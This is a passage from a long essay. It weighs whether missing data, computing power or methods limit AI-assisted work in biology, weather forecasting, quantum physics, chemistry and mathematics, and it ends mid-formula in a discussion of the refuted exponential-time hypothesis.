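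The test covered four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Other groups have reached similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, reported a simple method that beat the leading deep-learning ones. The question is still open, because *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes newer tests in which foundation models do better on some measures.

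These results don't prove that the problem is a lack of data, since a better model might do better with the same experiments. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and the leukaemia experiment covered only 124 of those pairs in one type of cell. A model can predict the rest only if most pairs follow a pattern that it can learn from the measured ones, and the interactions that biologists most want to find are exceptions to that pattern.

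### Weather and the state of the atmosphere

Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere well. To make a forecast, they also need its present state, meaning the temperature, wind and moisture everywhere at the starting time. They never know this exactly, and small errors in it grow. If an error doubles every T days, a forecast stays useful for

t = T × log₂(E / e₀)

where e₀ is the error at the start and E is the largest error the user will accept. With a doubling time of one day, instruments that were ten times more accurate would add only 3.3 days, and making them another ten times more accurate would add 3.3 more.

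The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that, in the real atmosphere, better measurements can extend forecasts only up to a limit. Errors in small features, such as individual gusts, double much faster than errors in a whole storm system, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total could never exceed eight. This limit is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect". Meteorologists have long put it at about two weeks for detailed forecasts, though some later simulations suggest a few days more.

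In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested this limit with GraphCast, DeepMind's AI weather model. They started from a standard reconstruction of the weather on a given day in 2020 and ran a forecast. They then compared the forecast with the weather that actually followed, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated the process. After many rounds, the adjusted starting state produced a much better forecast.

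They did this for 732 starting times. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and still showed some skill after 33 days. The changes to the starting values were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such reconstructions. This suggests that a slightly different estimate of today's weather could be enough to forecast the next four weeks.

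The method requires data on the future weather, so it can't make real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also had roughly ten million starting values to adjust, and the adjustments could easily compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%.

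Vonich and Hakim followed up this difference in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to past weather whether the original forecast lacked data or had a faulty model. In a further trial, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' gains then shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that a second model can help separate the two sources of error.

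Another doubt is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast features. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour and one-hour time steps. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much faster, somewhat as in a physical simulation, and forecasts were useful for only 2 days. A model without rapid error growth may make a month-long forecast look easier than it is. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, and suggest that small features may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

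The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but forecasters need daily measurements as much as before. Vonich and Hakim averaged their corrections over all 732 cases and added this average to every starting state. The average captures recurring errors, which meteorologists could in principle learn in advance, but it reduced the forecast error by only 1% to 2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from corrections specific to each day.

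### Getting more out of existing data

Weather forecasting also shows that a field can seem to have too little data when it has enough. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. But today's AI models rival the best physical simulations after training on about 40 years of data.

The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and predict that the same weather would follow. A close match almost never occurs, because the atmosphere can vary in so many ways. A neural network learns a general rule for how the weather changes over a few hours, and it can apply what it learns from one region to another. It also works with coarser data, in which errors grow more slowly. An estimate of how much data a field needs, like an algorithm's running time, therefore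 applies only to a known method.

The 40 years of records are a product of much earlier work. Duraisamy, crediting his colleague Karen Willcox, points out that AI weather models became possible only after more than 50 years of research on simulators and on ways to combine them with sensor readings.

AI could also make some of the unusable data on drug binding usable. Landrum and Riniker say the best way to decide whether two assays are comparable is to read the original papers, but they considered this infeasible at scale. One common target, the heart protein hERG, had 2,020 assays. An AI agent could now read all of those papers and record the conditions of each assay. *CAPRICHO*, a program released in 2026, uses a simpler method and flags doubtful entries so that researchers can decide which to keep.

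Reading the original papers can't always explain conflicting data, either. Landrum and Riniker traced many of the inconsistent Ki values to 32 assays on one human enzyme, all from papers with the same corresponding author. They went back to the papers and found too little information to explain the differences. Unless the original researchers kept better notes, somebody will have to repeat the experiments.

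Careful planning can also reduce the number of new measurements. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds blocks an enzyme. A chemist who tests them one by one will need about 500 tests on average. If the compounds don't interfere with each other, the chemist can mix half of them together, test whether the mixture blocks the enzyme, and keep halving the group that contains the active compound. This takes 10 tests. No plan can guarantee success with fewer, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns and there are 1,000 possible answers. To do better, the chemist would need a test that reveals more than yes or no, or a reason to rule out half of the compounds beforehand.

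### Choosing better experiments

Real research rarely comes with such a neat plan. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments in practice, using eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

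The main score compares how much computation the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its score comes from the other seven. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

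If this ability carried over to biology, it would be worth even more there, because experiments cost more and take longer. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose results could be scored with little noise, typically in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Biologists usually work without a reliable score. They may want to help patients, for example, while their experiment measures the activity of a few genes in a dish.

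Noise would probably cause more trouble as well. The strongest human experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated anything. This did limited harm on tasks with little noise, but it could do more in drug research. A chemist comparing compounds across the assays in ChEMBL would often see a twofold improvement caused by noise alone.

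Efficient researchers also skip experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction the noise allowed. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested specialized models on cells and found that they could not reliably beat an average. General-purpose AI might do better, but a biologist has less reason to trust a prediction enough to skip the experiment.

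TasteVal also gave every participant a problem to solve, but in a laboratory somebody has to choose which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions in TasteVal and found none with a component that was new to the literature, although the human experts had not produced one either.

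Finally, the code in TasteVal usually did what the researcher asked. But in a wet laboratory, cells die and samples become contaminated, so an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea it tests. Experiments also take as long as the biology requires. If each round of a cell experiment takes three weeks, a laboratory can complete about 17 rounds in a year. It can run more experiments side by side, but it can't use their results to plan the next round until the cells have grown.

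## How data and computation replace each other

Physicists and chemists can usually measure a property of a material, calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, or predict it with a model trained on earlier measurements and calculations. Data and computing power can therefore make up for a lack of each other, so missing data and the hardness of a problem are often not separate limits. Biologists usually have fewer options, and often have to wait for an experiment to learn how cells respond to a drug.

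### Learning ground states from examples

Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* that data can replace computation for a large class of quantum systems. Their theorem concerns families of related materials. For example, a magnet of n spins on a grid might have m numbers that a physicist can adjust, such as the coupling strength between each pair of neighbours. Each choice x of these numbers gives a slightly different magnet with its own ground state. The physicist has examined the ground states for some choices of x and wants to predict the others.

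The theorem applies if each spin interacts only with spins near it and the interactions change smoothly with x. The energy gap above the ground state must also stay larger than a fixed value for every x. This keeps the whole family in one phase of matter, because the gap closes where one phase gives way to another. Finally, the property must be one that the physicist can work out by looking at a few spins at a time. The method then works as follows:

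1. The physicist picks N values of x at random and obtains the ground state for each one, from an experiment or a calculation.
2. In each ground state, the physicist measures every spin along one of three directions, chosen at random. Theorists call the list of results a classical shadow. It takes about three bits per spin, whereas the full quantum state takes about 2ⁿ numbers.
3. For a new x, a program adds up the N shadows with weights that depend on how the new x differs from each of the old ones.
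4. The program calculates the property from this weighted sum.

A single shadow is a very noisy record of a state, but much of the noise cancels over many examples. The examples are also informative about each other because, as long as the gap stays open, a small change in the couplings can change a local property only a little. The property is then a smooth function of x, which the program can approximate by adding together a limited number of slowly varying waves.

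The number of examples grows roughly as

N = m^(c/ε)

where ε is the average squared error and c is a constant. For a fixed error this is polynomial in m, and the computing time is too. But the numbers can be absurd. With 100 adjustable couplings, an ε of 0.1 and c equal to 1, N would be 10²⁰. Huang and colleagues showed that no method can do much better without stronger assumptions about the materials.

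They also showed that if a program with no examples to learn from could match the guarantee in polynomial time, even just for single spins in two-dimensional magnets, it could also solve NP-complete problems quickly. Most theorists believe this is impossible.

Somebody still has to do the hard work of obtaining the N ground states. In the worst cases, even a real magnet might not settle into its ground state, and then there would be no examples. Huang and colleagues warn that the data could be difficult to get. They partly answer this objection with an artificial family of systems. A quantum process could produce examples of these systems efficiently, but a program without examples would fail if factoring large numbers is as hard as cryptographers assume.

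### How the number of examples fell

Later theorems need far fewer examples because they use locality, meaning that if there is a gap, a property at one place depends mainly on the couplings nearby. A magnet with 100 couplings, each either weak or strong, has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, far too many to sample. But if each spin responds only to its five nearest couplings, only 32 combinations affect it, and a few hundred random examples will include each of them several times. The same examples can be used for every other spin.

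Lewis, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a proof in *Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties*. If the program is given the layout of the spins, the number of examples needed for a fixed error grows only as the logarithm of the number of spins, so going from 100 spins to 10,000 doubles it. Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on size in *Predicting Ground State Properties*, provided the physicist decides in advance which property to predict. They also proved a similar result for a neural network, under extra assumptions about how the examples are chosen and how the training goes.

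These theorems still required many examples to reach a small error ε. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023) reduced the number to a polynomial in 1/ε by assuming only that the states change continuously with x, which does not require a gap. According to Wanner and colleagues, this polynomial growth holds when the number of adjustable parameters is fixed.

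Learning can work with far fewer examples than the first theorem would require. Huang and colleagues simulated a chain of 51 atoms with two adjustable parameters, and 20 examples were enough for good predictions. The examples came from three different phases, so the theorem did not apply. They also used 90 examples of a two-dimensional magnet with random couplings to predict correlations between spins. For most pairs of spins, the prediction was about as accurate as an estimate from 500 rounds of measurement on the true ground state.

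Jaderberg, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ground state observables from quantum computing experiments*, trained neural networks on data from a real quantum computer. They studied a magnet with up to 115 spins and one adjustable parameter, and used more than eight hours on an IBM quantum processor, plus a conventional supercomputer, to find approximate ground states at 45 settings of that parameter. Networks trained on about four-fifths of the settings predicted ground-state properties at the rest, with an average error below 1% for the 115-spin magnet. After training on all 45, the networks also predicted these properties at new settings close to a phase boundary, with average errors below 4%. Ordinary computers can still calculate this magnet's ground states with DMRG, which the team used to check the data. The experiment therefore shows that the approach works at this size, but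 not yet that quantum computers can supply data unavailable elsewhere.

The theorems fit chemical problems that involve smooth changes, such as stretching a bond, better than those that involve abrupt ones, such as replacing a carbon atom with iron. They also apply to systems described by a list of couplings on a fixed grid, which is a poor way to describe all possible drugs. Huang and colleagues discuss how the proof might extend to electrons, but a chemist who trains a model on organic molecules still has no guarantee that it will work on metal complexes.

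### Data as stored answers

Complexity theorists call this kind of help "advice", meaning extra information that is supplied to a program and that it can use for every input of the same size. Producing the advice may have taken an enormous computation, but the program does not have to repeat it. *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* (McClean, Rubin and colleagues, 2021) describes experimental data as a restricted form of advice, because the physical process that a chemist would otherwise have to simulate has already taken place.

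A chemist may be unable to calculate whether any series of reactions can turn simple ingredients into a complicated molecule. But if a plant makes the molecule, the chemist knows that a route exists and can start looking for a practical one. AlphaFold benefited in the same way from proteins that had already folded.

Without help from data, a simulation can be too slow to be useful. McClean and colleagues point out that, in general, even a quantum computer cannot follow every detail of a system faster than the system changes. Iron can take months to rust, so a full simulation of rusting could take months too. Chemists avoid this by estimating reaction rates from the height of the energy barrier. They trust this shortcut because it has agreed with many experiments, so it is also a model that benefits from data, although nobody trained it on a computer.

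Stored answers save computation only if people use them often enough. Suppose that a model needs N examples, each of which takes a time c to calculate, and then makes Q predictions that take a time s each. The total times are

direct calculation: Q × c

learned model: N × c + Q × s

If s is very small and training is quick, the model reduces the work by a factor of about Q/N. Training the model saves a chemist a lot of work if they need a hundred million energies, but wastes effort if they need only one.

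### Skala and the use of computation to make data

Chemists can also use computation to produce data that nobody has measured. Luise and colleagues did this to train Skala, a neural network that replaces the exchange-correlation formula in a DFT program. They trained it on about 400,000 accurate energy differences, most of them from calculations of CCSD(T) quality. The largest group was about 120,000 atomization energies, the energies needed to split molecules into separate atoms. These demanding calculations had to run only once. Skala's users get part of their accuracy, while computing time still grows as the cube of the molecule's size, as in ordinary DFT.

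The usual way to make DFT more accurate is to use a hybrid functional, which adds an ingredient from the Hartree-Fock method and typically raises the exponent to 4. Luise and colleagues compared Skala with leading hybrids on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 test sets. Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kilocalories per mole, against 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the best hybrid in the comparison, and Skala came first on 32 of the 55 sets. The weighting magnifies errors in sets where the energies are small, so these averages cannot be compared directly with the target for chemical accuracy. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that Skala takes about as long as a simpler functional on graphics processors. On ordinary processors it is slower for small molecules, but the difference disappears above 20 to 30 atoms.

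More varied data made Skala more accurate. Luise and colleagues tested this by keeping the network the same and changing only the training set. With data mainly on atomization and other basic energies, the network did about as well as a fairly simple traditional functional. Adding data on reactions and their energy barriers brought a modest improvement, and data on weak attractions between molecules and on different shapes of the same molecule reduced the error further. The network also learned from the data that the energy of motion electrons gain by avoiding each other should be positive. It mostly broke this rule when trained only on atomization energies, but followed it consistently when trained on the full set.

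The design of the network also mattered. When the team removed the part that passes information between different points around an atom, the average error roughly doubled, even though the training data were the same. The number of training examples grew from about 150,000 in version 1.0 to about 400,000 in version 1.1, from 2026. But the team also improved the network and the training procedure between versions, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from data.

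Skala is less accurate where it has little training data. On a separate test of 200 atomization energies, its average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 molecules that CCSD(T) describes well and 1.23 for all 200, which implies about 4.6 for the other 17. Those 17 are strongly correlated, and the training set contained no atomization energies for molecules of that kind because the methods that produced the data are unreliable for them. Skala also does not learn dispersion, the weak long-range attraction between molecules, and uses a standard correction instead.

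Solids were missing from the training data too. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.1 of Skala on solids without retraining it. For 13 forms of ice, its energies were off by only about 0.3 kilocalories per mole on average. Ice consists of separate water molecules, so it resembles the training data. In a benchmark on crystal structures, Skala consistently put the atoms too close together. Training on accurate reference calculations for solids might correct this, but those calculations take a great deal of computation.

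### OMol25 and inherited errors

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger but less accurate dataset. Released by Meta, it contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on about 83 million molecular systems. It covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, whereas most earlier calculations of this kind were on neutral organic molecules of fewer than 50 atoms. The work took billions of processor core-hours, and just one billion would occupy a 100,000-core machine for more than a year.

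Even this dataset depended on measurements. To get realistic examples of drugs attached to proteins, the team cut out the surroundings of binding sites from structures in the Protein Data Bank, then let the atoms move in a simulation and ran DFT on the results.

The main purpose of OMol25 is to train machine-learned potentials that replace DFT. The error of such a potential is

E(potential) − E(true) = [E(potential) − E(DFT)] + [E(DFT) − E(true)]

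Training on more DFT calculations brings the potential closer to DFT but does not correct DFT's own errors, because the training data does not contain the true energies. These errors do not average out like random laboratory noise, since repeating a calculation with the same functional and settings gives the same error.

OMol25 uses ωB97M-V, the hybrid that came closest to Skala. It is a good functional, but in the comparison by Luise and colleagues its average error was about 12 kilocalories per mole for the relative energies of different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms. A potential that reproduced ωB97M-V perfectly would have the same error, so training it on another billion core-hours of the same calculations would not help.

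Chemists need more accurate training energies to reduce inherited errors. They could recalculate part of a dataset with a more accurate method, or generate the next dataset with a functional such as Skala. A potential trained on Skala's energies would still inherit its weakness on strongly correlated molecules.

### Calculating a binding strength in a day

Chemists accept inherited errors because some calculations would take too long without a learned potential. One example is the simulation used to calculate a drug's binding free energy, which measures how strongly the drug attaches to its protein. Chan estimates that this simulation needs 10⁸ energy evaluations. Finishing it in a day would leave at most 0.86 milliseconds for each evaluation, so a DFT calculation that takes a minute is about 70,000 times too slow.

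Suppose the chemist instead runs DFT on 10,000 snapshots of the drug and the atoms around it, and fits a potential to the results. At a minute each, the snapshots take one machine about a week. A hundred machines can finish them in less than two hours because the snapshots don't depend on each other, whereas each step of the simulation needs the result of the one before. The chemist then uses the potential for the 10⁸ evaluations. Q/N is 10,000, so the chemist needs 10,000 times fewer DFT calculations. Starting from a general potential trained on a dataset such as OMol25 might reduce the number of new snapshots further.

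The potential also has to be fast. At a tenth of a second per evaluation, much faster than DFT, the simulation would still take 116 days. Chemists can shorten it by sampling fewer arrangements of the atoms, or by using a quantum calculation only near the binding site and a simpler formula elsewhere. Chan sees faster DFT mainly as a way to produce enough training data for the learned model, which would then be used to simulate the long timescales.

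A fast calculation of how strongly a drug binds can still be too inaccurate to be useful. The changes in energy and entropy when a drug binds are often similar in size and opposite in effect, so the binding free energy is small, and even modest errors can exceed it. Some of the potential's errors cancel when a chemist compares two similar drugs, but this cancellation is unreliable for drugs that bind in different ways.

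### Where data may not help

There may be quantum systems that no amount of data would let an ordinary computer predict. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, an essay from December 2025, describes what such a system would look like. It imagines systems of growing size, in which the number of independent parameters also grows, and some feature that depends on those parameters. Three conditions would have to hold:

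- A quantum computer can calculate the feature efficiently, so it cannot be too faint to detect.
- An ideal quantum computer can check whether a prediction of the feature is right.
- For randomly chosen parameters, an ordinary computer typically cannot calculate the feature efficiently.

If all three hold, there may be no machine-learning model that can predict the feature in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, even with training data. For the magnet with 100 couplings, examples could fail if the feature depended on all the couplings at once, in no simple pattern. The chemist would again face all 10³⁰ combinations, and knowing the answer for one would reveal little about the others.

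Many hard quantum problems do not meet the conditions for replacing computation with data. In the random sampling task that Google ran in 2019, the output often looks featureless, so there is no pattern to predict or check. A single molecule has one ground-state energy, which needs to be worked out only once. However, materials with a fixed number of adjustable parameters usually change smoothly as those parameters change, so a model can learn from examples.

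The essay's one qualifying demonstration is a Google experiment on a quantum chip, which measured how a disturbance spreads through a random quantum circuit run forwards and then backwards. That system was designed for the purpose, and no natural system is yet known to meet all three conditions. The essay presents the search for one as a research programme. It also suggests that quantum computers may be the only practical source of training data for molecules such as the FeMo-cofactor, but the calculation Chan's group did on ordinary computers and published a month later weakens that example.

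Molteni, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024, *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data*) designed learning problems in which the ground state of a material encodes a quantum computation. They proved that no ordinary computer can learn to solve these problems efficiently from examples, unless ordinary computers could match quantum ones when given a suitable string of advice. The energy gap in these materials shrinks as the system grows, so the result does not contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which requires a constant gap.

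A model can also fail on data that contain a very simple rule. In random strings of 50 zeros and ones where the number of ones is always even, any 49 digits look like coin tosses, and the rule can be detected only from all 50 together. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that relies on statistics of a few digits at a time cannot find such rules efficiently, and argues that neural networks trained in the usual way behave like such learners. The paper confirms this on error patterns in the toric code, a scheme for protecting quantum information. When the error rate exceeded about 11%, the network no longer learned that the number of warning signals is always even.

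Yet elimination can recover the rule for the 50 digits from about 60 strings in a fraction of a second. Because it needs so little data and computation, the only obstacle is the choice of learning method.

### A test for the binding constraint

A researcher can often tell what limits a project by imagining a large increase in one input while the others stay the same. The table applies this test to five problems.

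| Problem | More data alone | More computing alone | A better method alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity of an unlabelled lump of silicon | One measurement settles it | No help | Little help |
| Binding free energy, with a minute of DFT per step | Large help, by training a potential | Enough if each step runs 70,000 times faster | Large help, from faster steps or fewer of them |
| Spacing of atoms in crystals with Skala | Probably large help, from reference data on solids | Helps by producing those data | May help |
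| Band gap of diamond to within 1% with GW | Little direct help | Little help, since GW is already quick | Large help |
| Hidden rule in 50 random digits, with a standard neural network | Little help | Little help | Solves it at once |

The "more data" column needs some care because chemists can calculate some of the data, such as Skala's reference energies. In those cases, a faster wavefunction method would also relieve the shortage.

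Researchers can sometimes test whether data or method is the constraint by changing one while holding the other fixed. Luise and colleagues did this with Skala's training data and network. Both changes had a large effect, so neither data nor method was the only constraint. Better methods also reduce the need for computation. According to Xinhua's *China's new-generation large atomic model tops performance in materials discovery* (2026), the machine-learned potential DPA4 trains about ten times as efficiently as its predecessor for the same accuracy.

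The main limit changes as a project advances. A drug designer who starts with plain DFT is limited by computing speed. Once a learned potential cuts the calculation to a day, the DFT errors it reproduces may become the main problem, and the designer then needs better reference energies or a better functional. If those errors become small enough, the next limit will be noise in the measured binding strengths that chemists use to check their predictions.

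## Mathematics and algorithm design, where measurements are not needed

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that in pure mathematics and parts of computer science, the problem, the attempted solution and the decisive check can all stay inside a computer. These fields therefore show what AI can do when it is not limited by missing data. Someone still has to find the proof or algorithm and check it.

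### The record of 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture is that in every network that stays connected when any single link fails, one can choose closed loops that together use each link exactly twice.

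OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results. According to DeBardeleben, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. If each family counts as one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. The average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

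Records also fell quickly in the degree-diameter problem. The goal is to find the largest number of nodes a network can have if each node has at most d links and no two nodes are more than k steps apart. For three links and two steps, the answer is 10. For most larger values nobody knows, so a public table lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of d and k. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 combinations. Each of those 80 records changed 2.4 times on average, so many of the new records lasted only months.

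DeBardeleben warns that the table's log is incomplete for earlier years and that the timing does not prove that AI caused the burst. But the problem suits AI very well, because a program can confirm a record exactly, without a human referee, by measuring the distance between every pair of nodes in the proposed network.

### The cost of checking

Proofs take more work to check than networks. OpenAI supplied many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, but others still depended on human readers. Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew three because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. Three is a small share of the total, but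 a mistake can spread when new results build on unchecked ones.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. DeBardeleben expects formalization, independent review and correction to become the limiting work in mathematics. This is a less strict limit than a missing measurement, because checking a proof is a kind of reasoning, and AI can already do much of it.

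### What unsolved problems show

About nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI posed led to no published result. This reflects how hard it is to find proofs with one model and limited effort, and a different effort might have changed the result. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, to prove that a solution can break down in finite time.

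A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a particular problem. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will fail three times in a row 73% of the time. Researchers would need 29 attempts before the chance of failing every time dropped below 5%. Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because the model has the same weaknesses each time.

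Researchers also need to know how many problems a company tried. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to long-open problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but did not say how often it had spent that much without finding a solution. Without that number, nobody outside the company could calculate its success rate.

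The unsolved problems would be more informative if OpenAI tried them again with ten times the effort. If it solved many of them, the first attempt was probably too short, but if it solved almost none, they probably need ideas that the model does not easily produce. Neither result would measure intrinsic hardness, because a method can be very hard to find and still take almost no time to run.

### How two hypotheses fell

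Two standard problems in computer science illustrate this difference. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two junctions in a road network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n junctions. Researchers had found small speedups over the decades, but nobody had lowered either exponent, and many theorists came to believe that nobody could.

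The computer scientist Bill Gasarch explained why he believed 3SUM was hard in a draft from about 2024, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reason was mostly that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. He noted that a fast method for one NP-complete problem is hard to believe in because it would give fast methods for everything in NP, while a faster method for 3SUM would carry over to only 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

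*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude worked without human input for a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean.

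The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one with N rows and only D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but the user wants at most N²/√D of them. Calculating these one at a time takes about N²√D operations, while fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than N². Claude started from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the product into a tree of smaller calculations, and skipped every branch that led only to unwanted entries. Different entries share most of their branches, so this could have saved very little, but the algebraic identity in Coppersmith's method makes the saving large enough to reduce the total to about N²/D⁰·⁰⁶³ operations.

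Theorists already knew how to translate 3SUM and APSP into this table problem. They had designed the translations to show that the problem was hard, so they had no reason to make the translations efficient. Each step preserves only part of the saving in running time, which is one reason the final exponents are so close to 2 and 3.

Vassilevska Williams had come close to the same result years earlier, when she and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried the same approach on other identities without success. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave two publicly available Claude models a few pages of Akmal's notes from 2023 and two published papers. Each model found the main step with two prompts and roughly an hour of work. With the papers alone, neither model completed even the first part in three attempts, and one wrongly reported that a solution along that route was doubtful.

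### What the new exponents save

The new 3SUM algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of n² / n¹·⁹⁹⁹² = n⁰·⁰⁰⁰⁸. For a billion numbers this is 1.017, a task speedup of 1.7%, ignoring constant factors. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would gain as much in about two weeks.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give somewhat faster versions that make random choices, which affect the running time but never make the answer wrong. The table shows the gains for inputs on which the textbook methods need about 10¹⁸ steps.

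| Problem and input | New exponent | Gain in speed | Input size for a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 1 billion numbers | 1.9992 | 1.7% | about 10³⁷⁶ |
| 3SUM with random choices, 1 billion numbers | 1.998 | 4.2% | more than 10¹⁵⁰ |
| APSP, 1 million junctions | 2.9995 | 0.7% | about 10⁶⁰² |
| APSP with random choices, 1 million junctions | 2.998 | 2.8% | more than 10¹⁵⁰ |

In practice the new algorithms would be much slower than the old ones at these sizes, because they have what Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous" constant factors. Earlier researchers had sped up 3SUM only by powers of the logarithm of n, which theorists regard as a smaller achievement than any drop in the exponent. But the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, so ignoring constant factors, a speedup of even one factor of the logarithm would be far larger than 1.7%.

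Better versions may follow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are sure that the exponents can be lowered further, and Gasarch suggests 1.5 as a new conjectured limit for 3SUM. For a billion numbers, an algorithm that reached this limit would need about 32,000 times fewer steps than a quadratic one, again ignoring constants. Linear programming provides a precedent. The first method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, was slow in practice, but Narendra Karmarkar published a much more practical one five years later.

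The refutation also led to algorithms that are slightly faster in theory for some other problems, such as comparing the folded structures of two RNA molecules. For others, it removed the main evidence that they were hard but did not produce a faster algorithm. For example, the fastest known way to decide whether three of n points lie on a line still takes about n² steps, but 3SUM is no longer evidence that a faster way doesn't exist.

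### Other gains that are small in practice

Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a more famous belief about hardness. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in which a program must assign "true" or "false" to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions in the near future. He reported the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

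Apart from less important factors, the new algorithm takes

2^(a × n × log log n / √(log n))

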